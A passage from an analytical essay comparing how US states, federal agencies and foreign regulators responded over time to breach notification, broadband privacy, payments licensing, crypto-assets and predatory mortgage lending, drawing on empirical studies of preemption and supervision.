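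The fifty state laws therefore served as an experiment, but its results came too late to guide most states. When the first solid estimate appeared in 2011, 45 states already had a law. They had copied a rule that looked sensible before anyone knew whether it worked, and researchers still disagree about which provisions help.

### Revision in the states, and none in Congress

California has amended its law repeatedly, at very different speeds. The 2003 version did not cover stolen passwords. A later bill covered breached login details and barred firms from sending the warning to an email account whose login had been stolen (California Board of Psychology, 2013). It took effect in January 2014, about a year and a half after hackers published millions of LinkedIn passwords.

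The original standard for timing, "the most expedient time possible", lasted much longer. Florida put a 45-day limit in its first law in 2005. California, the first state to act, did not set a fixed limit until about twenty years later, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 446* (2025) set a 30-day limit for firms, starting in January 2026.

Congress held at least four hearings on data breaches in 2005 but has never passed a general notification law. Kesari traced proposals that failed in 2011 and 2014. Federal duties cover particular fields, including health records and publicly traded companies. Kesari argues that any general statute should set only a minimum standard that states can exceed, because one that repeated what every state already requires would achieve little and might stop states from improving on it.

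Congress took a different approach to unsolicited commercial email. Nevada passed the first state spam law in 1997, and by 2003 more than thirty states had one. California then passed the strictest, which banned advertisers from emailing people without their consent and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, the day the federal CAN-SPAM Act came into force. The federal act let advertisers email anyone until the recipient told them to stop, and it displaced state laws on commercial email except where they dealt with falsehood or deception.

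The act gave the whole country a rule at once, about six years after Nevada's. It also ended the experiment with prior consent before California's version took effect. More than twenty years later, Congress has kept the same basic rule and no state can test prior consent, so Americans who want to know how consent rules work have to look at other countries, such as Canada.

### One agency's label, another agency's power

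Internet providers can see much of what their customers do online. In 2008 Congress learned that several providers had let an advertising firm, NebuAd, examine customers' browsing to target advertisements, while giving those customers little or no notice. Two federal agencies had an interest in the problem, but the law did not let both work on it.

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency power over unfair business practices but exempted common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all customers on reasonable terms. Another agency already supervised them, and the Ninth Circuit explained in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018) that the exemption was meant to prevent conflict between agencies. In 1934 Congress moved oversight of telephone companies to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

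The FTC's power over internet access depends on how the FCC classifies broadband. The FTC can police it if it is an "information service", but if it is a "telecommunications service", only the FCC can, because providers are then acting as common carriers.

Until 2015 the FCC classified broadband as an information service. That year it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block, slow or favour particular traffic. The order took effect on June 12, 2015 and, as a side effect, ended the FTC's authority over broadband service.

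The FCC now had a privacy statute to enforce for broadband, but its detailed privacy rules dealt with telephone calls, and it had decided not to apply them to broadband. For the time being it relied on the statute's general duty to protect customer information. In March 2016 it reached a $1.35 million settlement with Verizon Wireless, which had been inserting tracking codes into customers' web traffic.

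Formal rules adopted in October 2016 would have required providers to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive data, including browsing history and precise location. Providers would also have had to notify customers of breaches within 30 days, which would have given broadband users the national notification rule that Congress had failed to pass. The consent rules could not take effect before December 2017.

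In March 2017 both houses of Congress voted narrowly to cancel the FCC's whole package of broadband privacy rules, and the president signed the resolution on April 3. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which also forbids an agency to issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation. The FTC did not regain its power over broadband privacy, because the resolution left broadband classified as a common carrier service.

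### When no federal agency could act

Meanwhile a lawsuit had put the FTC's remaining powers in doubt. AT&T had sold iPhone customers "unlimited" data and from 2011 sharply slowed their connections once they had used a certain amount, whether or not the network was busy. The FTC sued in 2014. AT&T argued that it was a common carrier because it sold telephone service, and that this exempted all its business from FTC authority.

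On August 29, 2016, a panel of three appeals judges accepted a reading of the law that put phone companies beyond the FTC's reach, even when they ran websites, sold video or installed home security systems. The FCC could regulate only their conduct connected with communications. Both agencies acknowledged the potential gap, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*.

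On May 9, 2017, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case, and its order in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2017) barred lower courts from citing the panel's ruling as precedent. On February 26, 2018, eleven judges unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that the exemption covers a company only while it is acting as a common carrier.

| Period | Who could police the broadband service | Who could police a phone company's other businesses |
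|---|---|---|
| Until June 11, 2015 | FTC, case by case | FTC |
| June 12, 2015 to August 28, 2016 | FCC, under a general duty | FTC |
| August 29, 2016 to May 8, 2017 | FCC, under a general duty | No federal agency, in the nine western states that the court covers |
| May 9, 2017 to February 25, 2018 | FCC, under a general duty | FTC, with its power in dispute |
| February 26 to June 10, 2018 | FCC, under a general duty | FTC |
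| Since June 11, 2018 | FTC, case by case | FTC |

The complete gap therefore lasted a little over eight months and did not cover the whole country. Even then, state attorneys general could bring cases under their own laws against deception. One federal agency always had some formal power over broadband, but from April 2017 to June 2018 it could not reissue its rules and, under new leadership, was trying to stop regulating broadband.

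The gap nearly became much wider. In December 2017 the FCC voted to restore broadband's old classification and return broadband to the FTC. Kelley Drye's *Support for FTC Jurisdiction Over Broadband* pointed out that the AT&T appeal, which would decide how the classification affected the FTC's authority, was running in parallel, an overlap nobody had planned. Had the panel's reading survived, the FCC would have passed broadband to an agency with no power over any provider that also sold telephone service, which included most of the largest ones. The FTC settled with AT&T for $60 million in November 2019, eight years after the slowdowns began.

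### What the states did

Nevada and Minnesota already limited what internet providers could disclose about their customers. Elsewhere, the city of Seattle responded fastest, using its power over cable companies to require them to get consent before sharing browsing data. It gave them until May 24, 2017 to comply, seven weeks after the repeal.

Legislators in many states introduced bills to replace the FCC's rules, but few passed. Maine's consent law, enacted in 2019, took effect in July 2020, more than three years after the repeal. California's broadband bill stalled in 2017, and the next year legislators replaced its text with a general privacy law. That law covers internet providers, but it lets customers object to the sale of their data instead of requiring their consent first.

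States were quicker on net neutrality. Washington State passed a law in March 2018, and it took effect within days of the end of the federal rules in June. California passed its own that September, although lawsuits kept the state from enforcing it until 2021. When the FCC repealed its rules, it also tried to bar states from adopting similar ones. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2019, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate a field cannot displace state law there either. This limits the damage from a regulatory gap, because an agency that stops regulating cannot easily prevent states from doing so, although Congress can, as it did with spam.

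The FCC reclassified broadband again in April 2024. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect and struck it down on January 2, 2025, holding that broadband providers offer only an information service. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that courts had previously upheld both of the FCC's opposite readings because they deferred to an agency's reasonable view of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024. Unless Congress acts, the FCC now has no general direct role in broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remain in force.

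The FCC changed its position three times in nine years. This does not count as fast revision, because each change came after a new party took the White House, and the FCC never waited for evidence about how the previous rule had worked.

### The three times

| Measure | Breach notification | Broadband privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | April 2002, payroll break-in | 2008, the NebuAd tests |
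| Time to first action | 15 months | Nearly 8 years for a federal agency; Nevada and Minnesota already had laws |
| Time to full coverage | 16 years and 3 months | Not reached after 18 years |
| Time to revision | In California, about 1.5 years for stolen passwords and 20 for a fixed deadline | No replacement since the repeal in 2017 |

The starting dates are debatable. The FTC began collecting identity theft complaints in November 1999, and counting from then adds about two and a half years to the first two figures for breach notification. For broadband, "full coverage" means a binding rule on how providers may use customers' data. The general ban on deception covers everyone, but a provider can usually comply by disclosing what it does.

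Breach notification is a test case for authority split between states and a federal government. One state's early law exposed a problem, and most other states acted on it within a few years, but the last customers to be covered waited more than a decade longer than the typical customer.

The broadband case tests an unusual kind of fragmentation among agencies of one government, because Congress had divided authority between the FTC and the FCC so that their powers would not overlap. Neither agency could act as a backup for the other, and whenever authority shifted, customers depended on an agency that had just taken over and did not yet have rules in place.

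## Digital payments and crypto-assets: state licences, sandboxes and federal law

PayPal opened its email payment service to the American public in late 1999. Most states already licensed "money transmitters", a category created for companies that wired cash or sold money orders, so they could regulate PayPal without passing a new law. In February 2002, Louisiana told PayPal to stop serving the state's residents until it had a licence.

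A payments start-up that wants customers nationwide must still file a registration form with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, and then apply for a licence in nearly every state. States typically ask for audited accounts, a business plan and background checks on owners and executives. They also require a minimum net worth, safe assets equal to the money the company owes its customers, and a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the company can't. Moving money without a licence in a state that requires one is a federal crime, even if the owner did not know about the requirement. Getting all the licences can take a year or more, so many start-ups work through a bank or a company that already has them.

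Most customers had some protection early, but New Mexico and South Carolina, the last states to pass licensing laws, did so only in 2016, and Montana never did.

In Britain a payments company needs one authorisation, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA oversees how financial firms treat their customers nationwide and has three months to decide on a complete application.

### Attempts to simplify the state licences

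The states have known for decades that their laws differ more than necessary. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts uniform state laws, proposed one for money services in 2000, but only about a dozen states and territories adopted it. In May 2017 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state regulators, promised a single integrated system of licensing and supervision by 2020. In February 2018 seven states agreed to accept each other's work on parts of a licence application. In 2020 the states began to examine the largest payments companies jointly, replacing dozens of separate examinations.

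The conference's model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, followed in 2021. It gives states common definitions and common formulas for net worth and surety bonds, and by 2025 about thirty states had adopted all or part of it. A company still needs a separate licence from each state, but more of the applications now have the same requirements.

Pressure from the federal government may have made the states act faster. In December 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a charter for financial technology companies that make loans or payments but take no deposits. A company with the charter could have operated nationwide without state transmitter licences. The conference sued the OCC in April 2017 and promised an integrated system two weeks later. New York's financial regulator sued in May.

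The courts dismissed the first round of suits as premature because the OCC had not yet decided to accept applications. It began accepting them in July 2018, and New York sued again. In October 2019 a federal judge ruled for the state, holding that the "business of banking" includes taking deposits, and blocked the charter nationwide for companies that do not take them. An appeals court reversed that decision in June 2021 because the OCC had not granted a charter to anybody, so New York had suffered no injury. The court did not decide whether the charter was lawful.

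Four and a half years after the proposal, no company had the charter, and any applicant could still expect a lawsuit. The OCC has instead relied on an older licence, the national trust bank charter, which it granted to the crypto custodian Anchorage in January 2021 and conditionally approved for five more crypto companies in December 2025. Overlapping authority did not produce a faster rule here, because the first regulator could sue to protect its jurisdiction.

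### Britain's sandbox and Arizona's

The FCA announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016. Companies in the sandbox test a new product on a limited number of real customers, with some rules relaxed. The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and supported 50 companies, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. A case officer helps each successful applicant design its test and guides the company through authorisation. After about six months, the company reports its results and can apply to operate permanently.

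The fifty states were slower to create sandboxes for financial technology. Arizona passed the first state sandbox law in 2018, followed by Utah and Kentucky, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), a free-market think tank. The institute attributed the states' leading role to the lack of an effective federal programme. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had experimented with its own sandbox but lost interest by 2022.

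The FCA opened its sandbox before any US state did, although the simple model predicts that the first of fifty regulators should easily beat a single one. Market size probably explains much of the difference. The FCA could relax its own rules for the whole UK market. Arizona could waive only its own licence, for a state with about 2 percent of Americans, and a company that did well there still had to apply to the other states. Some regulators also disliked the idea of sandboxes. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, said, "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules."

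More than fifty countries copied Britain's regulatory sandbox before anyone had good evidence that sandboxes work. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic test, and it examined whether the British sandbox helped companies raise money. Because the FCA admitted companies in batches, the study could compare those that had just entered with those that would enter later. It followed 56 start-ups from the first five batches, quarter by quarter, from 2014 to mid-2019.

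In an average quarter, 6.1 percent of the start-ups raised any capital. Entering the sandbox raised that chance by about half, or 3.1 percentage points. It also increased the amount raised by an estimated 15 percent, or about $700,000 on an average deal. The researchers found almost the same increase when they compared 54 of the start-ups with 158 similar companies that never entered. By early 2022, 75 percent of the sandbox companies were still operating, compared with 60 percent of the others.

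The estimates for how often companies raised money and how much they raised are hard to reconcile. A company that raises money 50 percent more often, in deals no smaller than before, should raise about 50 percent more, not 15 percent. The 15 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. The amount is zero in about 94 percent of the quarters, so this kind of estimate depends heavily on whether amounts are measured in, say, dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that their results hold up under other methods, but the change in a company's chance of raising money is easier to trust.

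Companies did not enter the FCA's sandbox at random. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants, choosing those it considered genuinely innovative, and a company may have entered just as its product was becoming attractive to investors anyway. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outside researchers cannot compare companies that barely got in with those that barely missed. The gains in funding were larger for young and small companies, and smaller where the chief executive already knew financial law, which suggests that help with the rules was part of the benefit.

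The study measures the sandbox's effect on companies, but it could not yet measure any effect on their customers. Because it compares companies within one country, it can't show whether a national sandbox works better than several local ones.

### New York's BitLicense

Crypto-assets are digital tokens that people hold and trade through a shared electronic record, usually without a bank. FinCEN said in March 2013 that companies exchanging them for ordinary money had to register as money transmitters, but its rules target money laundering and do little to protect customers' deposits. In February 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy after losing customers' coins worth more than $450 million.

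New York was already investigating the industry. It proposed a special licence in July 2014, and the BitLicense took effect in June 2015, 16 months after the bankruptcy. Companies serving New Yorkers had to hold all the crypto they owed customers, keep enough capital, protect their systems against hackers and get approval for new products. A company could not avoid the rule by moving to another state, but it could stop serving New Yorkers, as several exchanges, including Kraken, did within weeks.

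The other states followed more slowly than they had with data breaches. Many interpreted or amended their money transmitter laws to cover some crypto businesses, while others decided those laws did not apply. Louisiana passed the next dedicated licensing law in 2020. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a licensing bill in September 2022, partly because he thought it premature to act before the federal government did. The exchange FTX collapsed seven weeks later. Newsom signed a similar bill in October 2023, with licensing due to start in July 2026.

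Newsom's veto is a clear case of a large state waiting for another government to act first. Breach-notice rules were also easier to copy than a licensing system, which needs examiners who understand the industry, and New York's early experience suggested that licensing might drive companies away.

### Securities, commodities and FTX

At federal level, the type of crypto-asset determines which agency has authority over it. The SEC regulates securities, which include any arrangement where people invest in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. If a token is a commodity, the CFTC can also prosecute fraud and manipulation in the spot market, where people buy and sell the token itself. But it can't require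 a spot exchange to register, keep customers' money separate from its own or admit inspectors.

The CFTC declared bitcoin a commodity in 2015. Two years later the SEC said that tokens sold to raise money could be securities, and it later sued many of the companies that issued or traded them. In 2023 both agencies sued Binance, the largest exchange, less than three months apart. The CFTC's complaint treated ether, the second-largest crypto-asset, as a commodity, while the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, suggested that nearly every crypto-asset except bitcoin was a security.

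No federal agency examined spot trading on either of FTX's two exchanges or checked where customers' deposits went. The main exchange had moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, where it obtained a licence under a new law, and it officially did not accept American customers. The separate American exchange, FTX US, held state money transmitter licences and had registered with FinCEN. About $8 billion of customers' deposits on the main exchange had gone, in effect, to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Three weeks later the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told the Senate that his agency had no authority to supervise spot exchanges.

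Spot trading in commodity tokens was a gap in federal regulation. A former regulator who argued in CoinDesk in 2021 for keeping many regulators had expected their overlap to leave room for experiment, but there was little overlap on spot exchanges.

The parts of the FTX group under stricter regulators did much better. LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that the CFTC supervised, stayed solvent and kept its customers' money intact. Japan had tightened its law after Mt. Gox and later thefts, requiring exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money from February 2023. FTX US had no BitLicense and did not serve New Yorkers.

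New York's licence did not fully protect the state's residents, however. At least 29,000 of them lost access to their money in the same month through Gemini Earn, a programme run by a company with a New York charter. The programme had lent their crypto to Genesis, a lender whose sister company held a BitLicense. They did not get it back until 2024.

### Federal law on stablecoins, but not on exchanges

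A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on trading incentives instead of holding a dollar for each token, collapsed along with a linked token, wiping out about $40 billion of market value. A month later New York issued guidance requiring the stablecoin issuers it supervised to back every token fully, redeem tokens promptly and have an outside accountant check the reserves each month. The guidance did not cover Tether, which issued the largest stablecoin, because a 2021 settlement with the state had already barred the company from doing business with New Yorkers, though customers in other states could still buy its stablecoin.

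In July 2025, three years after New York issued its guidance, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which has similar requirements for full reserves and monthly checks. The act must take effect by January 18, 2027, and from July 2028 it will bar exchanges from offering Americans stablecoins from issuers that do not qualify. States whose rules are substantially similar to the federal ones can supervise issuers with up to $10 billion of stablecoins, while larger issuers generally have to move to federal supervision. This is one of the better results for the idea of states as laboratories, since one state tried a rule and a version of it will soon cover the whole country. But nobody can separate New York's influence from that of TerraUSD's collapse, which would have pushed Congress towards full reserves anyway.

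Exchanges still have no equivalent law. The Clarity Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), most of the control would go to the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC. Critics see this as the industry's way of escaping heavy scrutiny, which its executives deny. On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 49–50, short of the 60 votes it needed (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November.

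Meanwhile, federal policy depends on who is president. The SEC policed crypto aggressively under President Biden. NPR described a radical change under President Trump, who appointed a former adviser to the industry to run the agency. In 2025 the SEC dropped its cases against Binance and Coinbase, the largest American exchange. Before the Senate vote, Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, complained that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without "clear regulatory oversight". He had an interest in the bill, but critics of the industry had said much the same after FTX collapsed.

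### Common rules and national licences in Europe

In the European Union, by contrast, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) sets common rules, and national regulators license the companies. A company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all 27. The European Commission proposed the law in September 2020. The stablecoin rules began to apply in June 2024, and the rules for exchanges and other service providers on December 30, 2024.

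Some EU member states had acted sooner, including Malta, which brought in a crypto licensing law in 2018. Under MiCA, companies already operating legally under national laws could continue without the new licence until June 30, 2026, but the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that member states could shorten this period. So for up to 18 months, whether an existing exchange needed the new licence depended on the country.

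Malta also licensed quickly under the new law. Two large exchanges, OKX and Crypto.com, announced Maltese licences within a month of the law taking effect. The regulator, the Malta Financial Services Authority, attributed this speed to its experience with similar rules since 2018 and called the country "an early regulatory adopter" (MFSA, 2025). Other regulators suspected that it was not checking applicants carefully enough. In April 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, opened a review of how Malta had licensed one unnamed company.

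ESMA published its findings that July. According to BusinessNow.mt, Malta fully met expectations on staffing and resources, largely met them on supervision and only partially met them on licensing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025) reports that the matters Malta left unresolved when it granted the licence included the company's governance, how it held customers' assets and open cases about money laundering controls. ESMA's reviewers questioned why Malta had not used the licensing process to get these problems fixed first.

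One company's file can't show that Malta's licensing was lax in general, let alone that companies chose Malta for that reason. But the system creates an incentive for regulatory arbitrage. Malta gains the jobs and fees from a company that settles there, while nearly all the customers a bad licence would hurt live elsewhere. If one of the 27 national regulators is careless, customers in the other 26 countries are also at risk.

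In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators asked for ESMA to supervise significant crypto companies directly. Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025) reported that they had found major differences in how national authorities applied the law. In December 2025 the Commission went further and proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto service providers. National finance ministers then narrowed the plan. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced their position of October 9, 2026. It would immediately move only the most significant cross-border companies to ESMA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its position.

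In *EU Friday*, the lobbyist Joost Mulder (2026) estimated that ten to fifteen crypto companies would move to ESMA supervision under the plan. He wrote that a board of national regulators could still pause most of the decisions ESMA's new executives made about them.

### The three times

In the table, times for crypto exchanges start at the bankruptcy of Mt. Gox in February 2014 and cover only customer-protection rules, not anti-money-laundering rules. Times for stablecoins start at the collapse of TerraUSD in May 2022, and times for payments start at PayPal's launch in late 1999.

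| System | Time to first action | Time to full coverage | Time to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American payments licences | Just over 2 years (Louisiana) | Not reached, because of Montana | More than 9 years since the states' promise of 2017, and unfinished |
| American crypto exchanges | 16 months (New York) | Not reached after nearly 13 years | 10 weeks for New York's custody guidance after FTX; no federal replacement |
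| American stablecoins | 1 month (New York) | At most 4 years and 8 months | Too early to measure |
| EU crypto exchanges | 4 years and 8 months (Malta) | 12 years and 4 months | 17 months since the Malta review, and unfinished |
| British crypto exchanges | Nearly 7 years | 13 years and 8 months, if the new rules start on time | Too early to measure |

New York's quick revision was January 2023 guidance that its licence holders should keep customers' crypto separate from their own. The BitLicense regulation itself has changed little since 2015. The EU's first action could also be dated earlier, because Germany's regulator was already applying general banking law to bitcoin dealers before Mt. Gox failed. Counting from July 2010, when Mt. Gox opened for bitcoin trading, instead of from its failure would add about three and a half years to each exchange figure except the revision times, without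 changing the order.

Britain's record is the strongest evidence here that a single regulator is not always quick. The FCA opened its sandbox two years before any American state, but its first rule to protect crypto customers, a ban on selling them crypto derivatives, took effect only in January 2021. Its full licensing system is due in October 2027, more than a year after the EU's transition ended. The FCA could open a sandbox under its existing powers, but ordinary trading in bitcoin was outside its remit. It had to wait for the government and Parliament to extend that remit, much as the CFTC is still waiting for Congress.

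## Mortgage and online lending: state laws, federal preemption and choice of regulator

Unlike the FCA with bitcoin exchanges, the central regulator of American mortgage lending, the Federal Reserve, already had the power it needed. Congress gave it broad authority over abusive home loans in 1994, but it first used that authority in 2008, after the market had collapsed. Some states passed their own laws in the meantime, but another federal agency then exempted many large lenders from them. Because the exemption covered only some lenders, economists could measure its effects, so this case has better causal evidence than the others.

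Until 1980, state caps on interest ruled out subprime mortgages, which charge borrowers with weak credit more than the usual rate. That year Congress removed the caps for first mortgages, and in 1982 it overrode state limits on many unconventional loans, including some whose balance grows over time. According to *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (White, Reid et al., 2011), Congress did not replace these state limits with federal safeguards until the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994. That act restricted only loans with annual rates 8 to 10 percentage points above the government's own borrowing rate, or with upfront charges above 8 percent of the loan. Lenders largely stopped making loans above these thresholds and kept lending below them. By 2005 about a quarter of all mortgages were subprime, but the act covered less than 1 percent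 of loans for refinancing and home improvement.

### North Carolina and the states that followed

North Carolina passed the first modern state law against predatory lending in 1999. It lowered the threshold for upfront charges from 8 to 5 percent of the loan. Above that threshold, lenders had to consider whether the borrower could afford the payments, and the borrower had to see a counsellor before taking the loan. The law also banned charges for paying off a loan early, known as prepayment penalties, on all mortgages under $150,000. These penalties can trap borrowers in expensive loans after cheaper ones become available.

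Thirty states and the District of Columbia had a subprime mortgage law by the end of 2007, but some of these laws did little. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) found that eight states had at first copied the federal thresholds, in several cases to stop cities from going further. Philadelphia and Cleveland had written their own ordinances, and lenders persuaded Pennsylvania and Ohio to override them. Only twenty states and the District of Columbia had stronger laws before 2007. By comparison, 45 states had breach notification laws within seven years of California's. Those laws probably spread faster because they required firms to send letters, whereas the mortgage laws threatened a profitable product.

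Georgia corrected a mistake in its law within six months. Under the law, in force from October 2002, investors who bought a loan could be held liable for the lender's violations. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's refused to rate securities that contained Georgia mortgages, which made the loans hard to sell. Georgia softened the law in March.

White and colleagues compared 1.2 million loans in states with and without such laws. The laws were associated with a 13 percent reduction in prepayment penalties and a lower risk of default, although the default estimate varied with which loans they included and how they classified the laws. Earlier studies had linked the strictest laws to less total subprime lending. Few of those studies checked whether the missing loans were abusive, so some creditworthy borrowers may also have lost access to credit.

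### The exemption of 2004

In August 2003 the OCC, which supervises national banks, declared that Georgia's law did not bind National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary, First Franklin. From February 12, 2004, it exempted all national banks and their operating subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised federally chartered savings institutions, or thrifts, had done the same for them in 1996. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow state laws.

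The OCC did not replace the state laws with equally strict rules of its own. Federal supervisors relied on non-binding guidelines, examinations and orders to individual banks. In 2008 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, and Oren Bar-Gill wrote that the problem lay "in the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative", not in uniform federal rules as such.

### What national banks did next

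Two lenders in the same town now worked under different laws. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used this difference to study about seven million mortgages from 2002 to 2005. They first compared how national banks' loans and other lenders' loans changed after February 2004, using only states with strong laws. They compared loans within the same county and month, so a local housing boom would affect both groups.

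The share of loans with a prepayment penalty rose by about 15 percentage points more at national banks than at other lenders, in a sample where about 30 percent of loans had one. The penalty periods also lengthened by four months, compared with an average of eight months. National banks made relatively fewer interest-only loans, which the state laws had not restricted. This suggests they were responding to the exemption rather than taking more risk of every kind.

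National banks and other lenders might have diverged in 2004 anyway, for example because a change in interest rates affects large and small lenders differently. Di Maggio and colleagues therefore subtracted the gap that opened up between the same two groups in states without strong laws. The effect on prepayment penalties shrank but remained statistically significant. The drop in the credit scores of national banks' borrowers, relative to other lenders' borrowers, shrank from 41 points to 10, so most of the original decline had little to do with escaping state law. They also paired each national bank loan with a similar loan from another lender in the same ZIP code and quarter, and estimated the rise in prepayment penalties at 18 points.

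The data cover only mortgages that lenders bundled and sold to private investors. After the exemption, national banks became about 5 percentage points more likely to sell their loans. Rating agencies had worried about loans that might break state law, and the exemption removed that worry about national banks' loans. Some of the measured change may therefore come from loans that the banks would previously have kept.

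The exemption also seems to have weakened protection for customers of lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large market share, their competitors made about 5 to 6 points more interest-only loans, adjustable-rate loans and loans with delayed repayment. They did not add prepayment penalties, which state law still restricted. The published version of the study, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), emphasises loans with delayed repayment, which competitors made more attractive with low introductory rates.

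### Did more borrowers default?

Ding and colleagues examined whether loans from exempt lenders later defaulted more often. They followed about 1.1 million mortgages from December 2006 to December 2008. By the end, borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on 23 percent of them. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. After it, they were only 14 percent lower. To remove the part of that change that affected the whole market, the researchers divided it by the change at independent mortgage companies, which were still under state law. That left a 20 percent rise in the odds of default.

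The rise was about 1 percent for adjustable-rate refinancing in 2004 and zero in the next two years. Loans to buy a home did no worse than the market trend. The state laws were generally strictest on refinancing, so an effect there but not on purchases makes sense. The difference between fixed and adjustable rates is harder to explain, especially since the published article, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), found the most robust effect in adjustable-rate refinancing. The sample also leaves out loans that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on before December 2006. The evidence that national banks changed their loan terms is therefore stronger than any single figure for defaults.

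Mason, Kulick and Singer (2010), in *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws*, a paper that the American Bankers Association supported, objected that lenders outside the exemption had made the overwhelming majority of subprime loans. This is a good reason not to blame the OCC for the whole crisis but does not contradict the estimates of how exempt banks behaved. Their claim also became less true over time. Ding and colleagues found that in states with strong laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007.

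Mason and colleagues also argued that uniform rules lower costs for banks that operate in many states, and that stricter federal rules could fill the gaps the crisis had exposed. Warren and Bar-Gill could have accepted much of that. But borrowers in states with strong laws lost protection in 2004, and Congress did not pass stricter rules until 2010. Ding and colleagues favoured floor preemption, as did White and colleagues, which would have left the stronger state laws in force.

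### Two examiners, one bank

Mortgage borrowers were better off where states could add to federal protection, but the evidence on bank supervision is less favorable to the states. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examiner rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The schedule does not depend on how well the bank is doing, so any lasting difference between federal and state ratings should come from the examiners.

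*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners. In the 2013 draft, which covers 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 69 percent of the more serious ones. State examiners made most of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans during federal periods.

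Agarwal and colleagues rejected the explanation that following a lenient examiner with a strict one was a sensible way to save money, because state examiners actively reversed federal downgrades and became even more lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak. State examiners were also more lenient where their departments lacked money and staff. The researchers found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency.

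States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and fewer of their banks repaid the government's 2008 rescue money. A weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures, so this evidence is less convincing than the comparison of ratings for the same bank.

State mortgage laws were stricter than federal rules, but state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. This is probably because mortgage laws protect a state's voters from lenders that are often based elsewhere, while a bad rating from an examiner hurts a local bank that lends to local businesses.

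Alternating between federal and state examiners also weakened the protection that overlapping regulators can provide. Before the rotation, banks had both federal and state oversight in every period. Afterward, the stricter examiner was absent half the time, so supervision became more lenient.

### Countrywide and Washington Mutual

American banks can change their supervisor by changing their charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved from state to national charters in 2004, the year the OCC exempted national banks from the state laws. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Di Maggio and colleagues could show that the exemption was why they moved. Most banks that switched in those years were small, and mergers were the main cause of switching. National banks also bought independent mortgage companies, which could then avoid the state laws.

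Countrywide Financial, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, had a clearer motive for switching regulators. The OCC was examining its property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve had criticised loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due. In 2007 Countrywide became a thrift, which put it under the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attributed the move to this pressure from its previous supervisors.

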